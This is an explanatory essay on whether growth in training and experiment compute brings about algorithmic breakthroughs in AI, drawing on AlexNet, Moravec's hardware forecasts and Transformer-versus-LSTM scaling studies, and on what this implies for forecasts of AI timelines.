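# Whether growth in compute brings about algorithmic breakthroughs in AI, and what follows for forecasts of timelines

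## What it means for compute to bring about a breakthrough

Modern artificial intelligence systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer trains one by running data through it and changing the parameters a little at a time until the output improves. Training takes a lot of computing power, or compute. Over the past fifteen years or so, developers have used more and more compute, while researchers have found better training methods that achieve far more with a given amount of it. Large advances in method have often come soon after large increases in compute. If the increases brought about the advances, a forecaster can extrapolate compute, which grows fairly regularly, and expect new methods to follow. If they did not, the next advance might come next year, or the lack of it might delay progress for a decade.

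### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as inputs to progress at the frontier. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the most compute-intensive models, it has grown about fivefold a year.

Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas before, or instead of, a final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final runs behind its released models accounted for 9.6% of it. The shares for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest included experiments, but also generating training data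 and training models that were never released.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the way economists measure productivity. The estimate includes more than improvements in algorithms. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of it. He puts the yearly gain at "several times" but has little confidence in any particular number.

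*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could automate the economy, defines effective compute as raw compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose a developer uses 4 times as much training compute as last year, and better methods make each operation 3 times as productive. Effective compute is then 4 × 3 = 12 times as large. With last year's methods, the developer would have needed 12 times last year's compute to match the new model.

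The multiplication assumes that the 3 is independent of the 4, which may not be true. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains the problem using an innovation's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same benefit without the innovation. This factor is constant for some innovations but grows with training compute for others. In Forethought's invented example, a method might have a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP. If a developer uses a scale-dependent innovation like this, buying more chips will also increase "algorithmic progress". An observer who compares each year's models with an old baseline could then mistake the growing benefit of a single invention for a series of new ones.

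### Where an improvement becomes a breakthrough

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies frequently find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and once in a while very large ones of about 10. For forecasting, it is more useful to define a breakthrough as a change of method that opens capabilities the earlier method did not reach at any affordable scale than to set a threshold somewhere among the very large multipliers. A compute-equivalent gain describes such a change badly. The gain is infinite if no amount of compute would have given the old method those capabilities, and it is an extrapolation that nobody can check if some absurd amount would have.

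People disagree about which advances count as breakthroughs partly because there is no fixed way to measure an advance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. That is a lot for one idea, though it hardly sounds like a revolution. The paper adds that the estimate may be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively. The choice of test matters too. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on their predecessors by as much as the Transformer did, "at least on some benchmarks".

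Which advances count as breakthroughs also depends on what one thinks is still missing. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to current language models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the chain-of-thought methods of 2024. Someone who believes that language models are a dead end will regard the last few as refinements of the wrong approach. This disagreement affects forecasts. If progress is the sum of many small steps, the curve will be fairly smooth whatever determines the date of each one, but if a few large steps account for most of it, a forecaster needs some account of what determines when they come.

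### Four routes from compute to a breakthrough

*Compute can make an old idea useful.* Multi-query attention, a change to language models that saves memory, dates from 2019. According to Josephson, researchers at first tested it mainly on small models, for which memory hardly mattered, so its benefits were not obvious, but it became an important optimisation once models had grown. The training behind reasoning models may be a larger example. This training reinforces a model's successful attempts at problems, so, as Forethought points out, there is nothing to reinforce if the model almost never succeeds. Epoch AI's Ho thinks such training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. The date of a breakthrough like this depends far more on when there is enough compute than on when somebody had the idea.

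*Growth in compute can make the experiments needed to find a new idea cheap enough to run.* *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes, estimates that a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, costs roughly $200,000 and should cost around $30,000 in five years. If finding the right method takes many trials at that scale, those trials have only recently become affordable. Byrnes cautions that such reasons alone should not take anyone above about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years. Forethought notes that larger experiments also make a good idea easier to recognise, because a scale-dependent method beats a well-tuned rival by a wider margin and a researcher needs less judgement to spot it.

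This is the most contested of the four. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates the compute behind 36 innovations in two recent models and concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. This counts against any strong claim that new ideas depend on more hardware.

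Compute can lead researchers towards ideas that suit large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the methods of recent years may favour large training runs because researchers expected such runs and looked for methods to suit them. If compute had long been constrained, they might have found methods that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This would explain what kind of breakthrough the field gets, but it doesn't show that compute leads to more breakthroughs, because a field with less compute could have had just as many of another kind.

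*Compute can reveal where the present method fails.* Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that new paradigms have proved useful when an old one stopped converting scale into results efficiently. Until then, a company has little reason to risk trying an alternative. When scaling does stall, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories try out proposals they already have, after which scaling resumes. His point about incentives is persuasive, but the estimate of a few months is a guess that depends on one of those existing proposals being suitable.

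### Other explanations of the same pattern

Breakthroughs and compute could rise together for reasons unrelated to these routes. Breakthroughs may instead cause growth in compute, because a better method makes a larger training run more worth paying for. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* offers this effect as one reason why spending has climbed while efficiency improved. The order of events is only weak evidence of which caused which. Spending that a breakthrough attracts should come after it, but the compute that follows one breakthrough also precedes the next.

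Alternatively, investment may drive both compute growth and algorithmic progress. It pays for chips and researchers, and the new ideas may come from the researchers rather than the chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecast on the link from compute to algorithms, but acknowledges that the same investment process plausibly drives growth in both compute and labour. It cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If investment explains the link, a company that stopped buying chips but kept its researchers would go on finding new methods at much the same rate, whereas if compute is the cause, its progress would slow down.

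### Three views and a modelling assumption

The **compute-led view** holds that breakthroughs follow soon after compute rises, so waiting for them does not hold up progress. Forethought describes such a world, in which new sets of possible algorithms become available as compute passes the point where they begin to matter. It would be strong evidence against this view if compute kept growing severalfold a year for a long time while capabilities stalled and no new method appeared, or if a major breakthrough would have worked equally well on the machines of twenty years before.

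On the **bottleneck view**, the timing of a needed breakthrough doesn't depend on growth in compute, and progress has to wait for it. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of language models, argue that such a breakthrough is needed. As Astral Codex Ten summarises them, LeCun thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can) may come from within deep learning but not from language models, and Marcus thinks it will combine insights from deep learning with something else. The bottleneck view becomes less plausible whenever existing methods, with more compute and ordinary refinement, reach an ability that its proponents had said would need a new idea. It would also become less plausible if progress stalled and a replacement for existing methods appeared within months.

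The **acceleration view** allows that a breakthrough may arrive independently of compute and cause a sudden jump in progress. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that the human brain proves it exists, and that the resulting paradigm will need "frighteningly little training compute". The lack of a jump so far is only weak evidence against this, because one may still come. Stronger evidence would be machines reaching the full human range of abilities in small steps, each requiring more compute than the last.

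The **steady-trend assumption** is that algorithmic progress continues at a fixed yearly rate whatever happens to compute. It is a modelling choice and need not reflect anyone's theory of invention. Epoch AI's Ho says that in one of his own papers he modelled software progress as growing exponentially and depending only on time, which also implied, falsely, that all laboratories have equally good software at any given moment. If the rate of algorithmic progress changed after compute growth sped up or slowed down, that would be evidence against the assumption.

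### Why steady growth hides the difference

The model that Whitfill and colleagues use makes it plain why the record so far cannot decide between these positions. Let A be the efficiency multiplier in effective compute and E the experiment compute. They assume that

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra experiment compute helps and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. After a transition of some months, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Now let E grow at a constant rate, as total research compute roughly has. A then grows at a constant rate too, and on a chart it is indistinguishable from an A that depends on nothing but the calendar.

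The two give different forecasts when compute growth slows. In the earlier example, training and experiment compute both grow 4 times a year and efficiency grows 3 times. If compute growth drops to 2 times a year, the steady-trend assumption implies that efficiency still triples and effective compute grows 6 times a year. If experiment compute drives efficiency, efficiency grows only about 1.7 times a year and effective compute about 3.5 times. The bottleneck and acceleration views fit the same history, since both allow ordinary progress until it hits a bottleneck or accelerates. Their forecasts for a slowdown differ from those of the other views because neither ties the date of the decisive idea to chip purchases.

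AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a significant chance that growth in the inputs to AI development will slow in the near future, as developers reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending to estimate how much a slowdown might delay progress. They measure progress by time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. In their model, AI reaches a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. The four-year gap is more informative than the dates themselves, which rest on data up to 2025.

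How far we can rely on the gap depends on the equation above, which they assume rather than test. They do test another part of the model, and find that within two families of language models, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. But the algorithms are fixed within each family, so this test cannot show whether compute produces new ones. They also estimate roughly that including human researchers, whom the model leaves out, would matter little. Halving the growth rate of compute would then cut the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

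We also can't tell from scale-dependence alone what would happen if compute stopped growing. Forethought sees an argument in each direction. Past progress at constant compute was slower than the headline estimates, which suggests that future progress would be slower too. But if compute froze at a much higher level, researchers would have a pool of unexplored methods, and past rates are a poor guide to what it contains.

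Epoch AI's Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This may be a partial test, but it is at most weak evidence for the steady trend over the compute-led view, because Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation and training compute is the smaller part of what companies spend on research. A proper test would need a period in which growth in experiment compute also slowed.

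## Deep learning in 2012: old methods and new processors

In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet Large-Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It later became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. The win led computer vision researchers to adopt neural networks within a year or two. AlexNet is a good first test of whether compute brings about breakthroughs, because most of its methods were old and the processors it ran on were new.

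### The winning network

The contest ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They averaged the predictions of seven networks to get this result, but one network alone had an error of 18.2% and would still have won. On the images from the 2010 contest, other methods had reduced the error from that year's winning 28.2% to a published best of 25.7%, and AlexNet reduced it to 17.0%.

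The network had 60 million parameters. Training it took about 90 passes through 1.2 million labelled photographs, which lasted five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. These were graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once and that manufacturers developed for video games. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) puts the training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The network's size was limited by the cards' memory and by how long Krizhevsky and his co-authors were willing to train it. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

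### Old and new ingredients

Backpropagation calculates how a change to each parameter would affect a network's error. A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer parameters than a network that learns each position separately. Both methods were decades old by 2012. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces backpropagation to 1963, with later reinventions, and convolutional networks to the early 1980s.

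Two of the training tricks were much newer. Rectified linear units apply the function max(0, x) to their input instead of the smooth curve used in earlier networks. This function doesn't flatten out for large inputs, so the network learns faster. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. This stops units from relying too much on one another and makes the network less likely to memorise its training examples.

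| Ingredient | Date | Years before the 2012 win |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and the 1980s | 49 |
| Convolutional networks | Early 1980s; combined with backpropagation in 1989 | About 30; 23 |
| Neural networks on GPUs | 2005; easier from 2007, with Nvidia's CUDA programming language | 7; 5 |
| The ImageNet dataset | 2009 | 3 |
| Rectified linear units, as AlexNet used them | 2010 | 2 |
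| Dropout | 2012 | Under 1 |

Researchers in Switzerland had already broken records with GPUs. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether plain networks with many layers failed, as most researchers thought, or just needed more training. Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 digits in the test set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its error of 0.35% beat the previous record of 0.39%, set by a more complicated method. The network had no convolutional layers and was trained with ordinary backpropagation. Training took 114.5 hours on a single GTX 280 card, which ran the main calculations 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. At a fortieth of that speed, it would have taken more than six months. The researchers concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances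 in algorithms and software".

The following year, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reported record results for convolutional networks on two collections of small object images in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011). *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports a GPU speedup of more than 50 times. Krizhevsky and his co-authors noted that AlexNet's design resembled this work, but they used far larger images and 20 times as many training images as MNIST has. More than one group got record results from old methods within about two years, which suggests that the new hardware did more to determine the timing than any one person's insight. However, the groups read each other's papers, so these were not fully independent discoveries.

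### Moravec's forecast from hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made the general argument fourteen years before AlexNet. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he claimed that AI tends to improve at the pace at which its researchers get faster hardware. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but by his account the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), because researchers moved to ever cheaper machines as money became tighter and more groups shared it. Progress largely stalled. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country. Computer chess was the main exception to the stall. Its sponsors lent programmers their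 best machines, and it kept improving until a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

Moravec also thought that more compute changed which methods worked best. At 1 MIPS, a programmer's handcrafted code worked best. At 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure could set them better than a person could. Learning had already overtaken handcrafting in text recognition, and in 2012 it did so in object recognition too.

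He started his forecast with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye. It makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, and he predicted that home computers would have this much power before 2030. If one floating-point operation counts as one instruction, AlexNet's training averaged roughly a million MIPS over five and a half days. That is about 1% of his figure for a brain.

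The forecast works only if the software arrives along with the hardware. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed instead that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. AlexNet is evidence against this early form of the bottleneck view, because AlexNet's central methods were available long before researchers had computers powerful enough to use them well.

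Moravec's own forecasts show how hard it is to derive a date from the compute-led view. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply enough computing power in about ten years. Nobody paid for such an effort, and by the mid-1980s his date was 2020 or 2030. His estimate of the computing power needed also rose a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 1990s. A forecaster who believes that compute determines progress still has to predict how much compute researchers can afford and how much the task will require.

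The thirty-year freeze is more mixed evidence than Moravec suggests. Researchers reinvented backpropagation and developed convolutional networks during those years, when AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS. They kept having new ideas without more compute, but had difficulty showing that the ideas were any good. Lack of money also limited more than just hardware, so we can't attribute the whole slowdown to slow machines.

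### Hardware that suited the idea

Moravec counted instructions per second regardless of the type of chip, but Hooker argues that the type matters too. She calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors are good at long, varied sequences of instructions, but they fetch data through a narrow channel. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications of large tables of numbers, which need data faster than that channel can supply it. The special AI computers of the 1980s didn't help much, because their designers had built them mostly for logic-based programs.

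Hooker calls it a "hardware fluke" that GPUs turned out to be well suited to this arithmetic. She notes that in 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games rather than for AI, which strengthens the case that growth in compute causes breakthroughs. The rival explanations, that breakthroughs attract spending on compute or that investment in AI pays for both, don't explain why GPUs existed. But the same fact makes forecasting harder. Someone extrapolating the power of ordinary processors would have missed a gain of 40 times or more from switching to GPUs, and would have had little reason to study the games market.

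Hooker also warns that hardware may now be holding other ideas back. Capsule networks, a 2017 design intended to fix weaknesses in convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips. If the next breakthrough needs a different kind of machine, buying more of the current kind won't bring it closer. Nobody knows how often this happens because, as Hooker acknowledges, it is hard to establish whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

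### Decades or a few years

AlexNet came 49 years after the first version of backpropagation and 23 years after researchers combined backpropagation with convolutional networks. But after CUDA made GPUs much easier to program in 2007, the MNIST record followed in three years and AlexNet in five. The time since CUDA is more relevant to the compute-led view, which is about how soon a breakthrough follows once there is enough compute. However, it is easier to tell in hindsight when there was enough. In 1989 nobody could have said how much compute object recognition would take, so a forecaster who fully accepted the compute-led view could still have been wrong by decades.

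Neural networks had lacked labelled data as well as compute. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that the networks of the 1980s had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation", and called the ImageNet dataset the "essential missing ingredient". Earlier collections of labelled images had typically held tens of thousands of pictures, whereas ImageNet had over 15 million. Faster chips alone would not have produced it, because its creators had to gather the pictures from the web and pay people online to label them.

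Data alone wasn't enough either, because the other contestants had the same photographs and finished far behind. The MNIST record shows that compute could be enough for an easier task. Cireşan and colleagues had only 60,000 digits, but they stretched and rotated them to generate a practically endless supply of new examples. Ordinary photographs required both compute and a large dataset, which became available at almost the same time. The breakthrough therefore came soon after ImageNet as well as soon after GPUs became easy to program, and we can't tell from this case how much of the credit belongs to each.

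Better hardware explains the newer training techniques less easily. In a test on small images, a network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older units. Krizhevsky and his co-authors said they could not have experimented with such large networks without rectified units. But a rectified unit just computes max(0, x), a very simple function that doesn't require a GPU. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2022 experiment in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques, including rectified units and dropout, to a digit-reading network from 1989. Its error rate fell by more than half with no extra compute or data. At least some of these techniques would have been useful in 1989 if anyone had thought of them.

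Finding rectified units earlier might have brought the breakthrough forward by a few years, assuming the data had been there, but hardly by decades. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro grows between 100 and 1,000 times a decade. At that rate, better hardware would provide the same sixfold saving in two and a half to four years. Dropout probably did depend on scale. It roughly doubles the number of training steps and deals with a problem that is most severe in large networks, so researchers with small networks and slow machines had less reason to look for it.

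### What the breakthrough did to compute

Training compute grew faster after about 2010 than before, and some of that growth must be an effect of the breakthrough. A network trained in under a week on two gaming cards had beaten every other method, and its makers had said that a larger one would do better, so companies had an obvious reason to pay for larger ones. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were among those that adopted deep networks.

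Epoch AI argues that better algorithms also raise spending on compute by making AI services cheap and good enough that customers buy more of them in place of other things, such as human labour. During the deep learning era, spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. This growth may not continue. Spending on computers in general reached about 1% of GDP in 2000 and then declined as a share of the economy, even though computers kept getting better. Epoch AI expects AI spending to avoid such a decline as long as better systems create new uses.

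The breakthrough also changed chip design. Hooker notes that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to build for methods they expect to last. After deep learning succeeded, they began designing chips around its arithmetic. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would help create a market for it. For breakthroughs after 2012, the order of events is therefore weaker evidence that compute brought them about than it was for AlexNet.

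Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how much compute and algorithms each contributed to later progress on ImageNet. Their model predicts a network's accuracy from its training compute, the size of its dataset and its year of publication, which is a proxy for better algorithms. To work out how much each factor contributed to the improvement from an older network to a newer one, they replace the older network's year, compute and data with the newer one's, one at a time, and average the effect of each replacement over every possible order.

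"Algorithmic progress in computer vision" attributes about 65% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 2015 network, to algorithms and 35% to compute. For a later pair, ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, it attributes only 25% to algorithms, 50% to compute and 25% to data. Epoch AI puts the split over the whole period at roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. The paper also finds that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had earlier estimated 16 months, a figure Ajeya Cotra used in her Bio Anchors forecast of AI timelines.

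The roughly equal split does not mean that 45% of the progress would have happened without more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu say they assumed a steady trend because they had too little data to estimate how the rate changed over time. The estimated effect of publication year therefore covers everything that improved over time, including methods that researchers found through larger experiments and methods that work only in large networks. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an example of the second kind from Karpathy's experiment, in which a miniature Vision Transformer, a modern design, performed poorly with only as much compute as the 1989 network.

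## The Transformer: one invention whose benefit grows with compute

Language modelling changed method in 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer. Its advantage over the design it replaced seems to have grown as developers trained larger models. If that is right, a good part of what forecasters count as yearly algorithmic progress is the growing benefit of a single invention, and that part would stop when compute stopped growing.

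### From LSTMs to Transformers

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Before 2017, most of the best ones were LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, a design from 1997. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time, updating a memory of fixed size after each token and using it to predict the next. It can't process the thousandth token until it has finished the 999th, so much of a GPU's capacity for parallel calculation goes unused. Long passages are also a problem, because a detail from the first sentence has to survive hundreds of updates to be useful in the last.

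For each token, a Transformer calculates how relevant each earlier token is and combines information from all of them in proportion. This operation, called attention, connects the thousandth token directly to the third rather than through a running memory. During training the whole text is available from the start, so the network can process all thousand positions at once by multiplying large tables of numbers, which GPUs do best. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and a trained Transformer still has to write its answers one token at a time.

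Keeping GPUs busy saves time and money, but it doesn't reduce the number of arithmetic operations. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count operations, so they leave this advantage out. They can still measure whether a Transformer learns more than an LSTM from each operation.

### How fast algorithms seem to improve

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Using data on language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, or 22,000-fold over the period. Ho and other colleagues got higher figures in 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also gives a higher figure. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved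 capability falls. Epoch AI's Anson Ho collected these estimates in 2026 and added his own best guess.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), two other methods | 10 and 20 times | 2 to 400; 7 to 40 (95%) |
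| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| MIRI (2025) | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's best guess (2026) | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The ranges are wide because both methods of estimation are unreliable. One is to pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. There are few models to compare, and the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in a month compounds to 5^12, or more than 200 million times, in a year. The other method is to fit a statistical model in which performance depends on compute and date. This goes wrong if the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models. Ho concedes that, after correcting for this, progress might be as much as nine times slower than his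 2024 paper found.

Ho still thinks efficiency gains of "several times a year" are about right, because quite different methods agree on it. But his own best guess of 10 times a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Both are Transformers, and the visible differences between them are far too small to explain a factor of a million.

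### Searching for the missing inventions

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one part for its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

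Most of the effects were small. A newer activation function, the simple formula each unit applies to its input, saved a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each token's position saved a factor of 1.44. Changes to the learning rate schedule saved less than 5%. The largest savings came from moving a step that rescales the network's signals and from using a better optimiser, each of which saved a factor of a little under 2.

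Even these figures overstate the total. The separate savings from four of the changes multiply to a factor of about 3.4, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute. The old parts worked better together than each did in a modern network. After adding estimates from the literature for changes they hadn't tested, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, they could still account for a factor of less than 100 out of the 22,000.

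They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A Transformer with 2017 components improved with compute almost as steeply as the modern one, which suggests that the growing advantage comes from the original invention rather than from later refinements.

The other innovation whose benefit grew with compute corrected an earlier mistake. Training compute is roughly six times the product of the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. Ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann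 and colleagues at DeepMind found, in work on a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The two rules give much the same results at 10^20 FLOP, but by 2 × 10^23 FLOP the newer one is nearly 10 times as efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a 6,930-fold gain since 2012. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together supplied a factor of 2,700, and everything else supplied a factor of about 2.6. By 2025 the total reached 21,400, with a factor of 846 from the Transformer and almost 10 from the correction. Because gains multiply, the paper calculates shares on a logarithmic scale, where the two innovations make up 91% of the 2025 total. A later revision cuts the 2023 figure to 3,360 but still attributes most of it to the same two innovations.

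Forethought shows that most of this gain depends on rising compute. If every training run since 2017 had used 10^18 FLOP, the gain by 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so someone with a fixed budget of that size would have seen very little further improvement over the eight years.

### One invention that looks like steady progress

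The fitted curves make it possible to see how the illusion of steady progress arises. Part of the loss, about 1.9 in these experiments, would remain however good the model was, because text is not fully predictable. For training compute C, the rest of the loss is

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

2017-style Transformer: 74.9 × C^−0.089

The Transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute rises, because its exponent is larger. Its gain at a given level of compute is the amount of compute an LSTM would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the Transformer used. This ratio grows in proportion to C^0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain.

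A hypothetical developer adopts the Transformer at 10^15 FLOP and never changes the algorithm again, but buys 4.2 times as much compute each year, the historical rate Gundlach and colleagues use.

| Years since adopting the Transformer | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^15 | 6 times |
| 3.2 | 10^17 | 29 times |
| 6.4 | 10^19 | 130 times |
| 9.6 | 10^21 | 600 times |
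| 12.8 | 10^23 | 2,700 times |

Anyone comparing these models with LSTMs would report very steady algorithmic progress of about 60% a year for thirteen years, even though nobody in the example has had a new idea since the first day. Compared with the previous year's Transformer, algorithmic progress is zero. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, fast progress against an old baseline therefore doesn't guarantee any progress over today's models.

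The curves also imply that with the 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP that AlexNet used in 2012, a 2017-style Transformer would already have been about 50 times as efficient as an LSTM. Nobody had built one by then, more likely because some of the ideas were missing than because computers were too slow. Researchers developed attention and several techniques for training very deep networks only in the mid-2010s. This counts against a strict compute-led view, on which hardware determines when an invention appears.

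But growth in compute may limit how late such an invention can come. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without the Transformer. By then, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, which researchers would find hard to overlook. The lack of such a breakthrough is therefore less likely to hold up progress for decades than the lack of one that gives the same modest benefit at any amount of compute.

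### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

These results come from very small models. The Transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Epoch AI's Ho notes that the runs used 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, whereas the conclusions concern 10^23. He calls this "heroically extrapolating". The gap to the largest training runs is even wider, because the 10^23 figure comes from a trend across notable models and the largest runs are now closer to 10^26.

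Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated total over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% in each direction, while keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP as measured. The total gain fell from 3,360-fold to 485-fold with the smaller difference and rose to 35,860-fold with the larger one. The two innovations accounted for most of the gain in every version, so the claim about their share is more robust than the estimate of the total.

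The LSTM's slope is the weak point in this comparison, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Earlier findings also conflict. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers improved more steeply than LSTMs on speech, but Bansal and colleagues found little difference between Transformers and designs that mixed in LSTM components.

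But the method may miss some scale-dependence. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts models as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites later work that puts the gain at sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one case and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in another, growing with compute in both. The two estimates don't agree well, but both suggest that more than two innovations are scale-dependent.

### Byrnes's inventory and the replies

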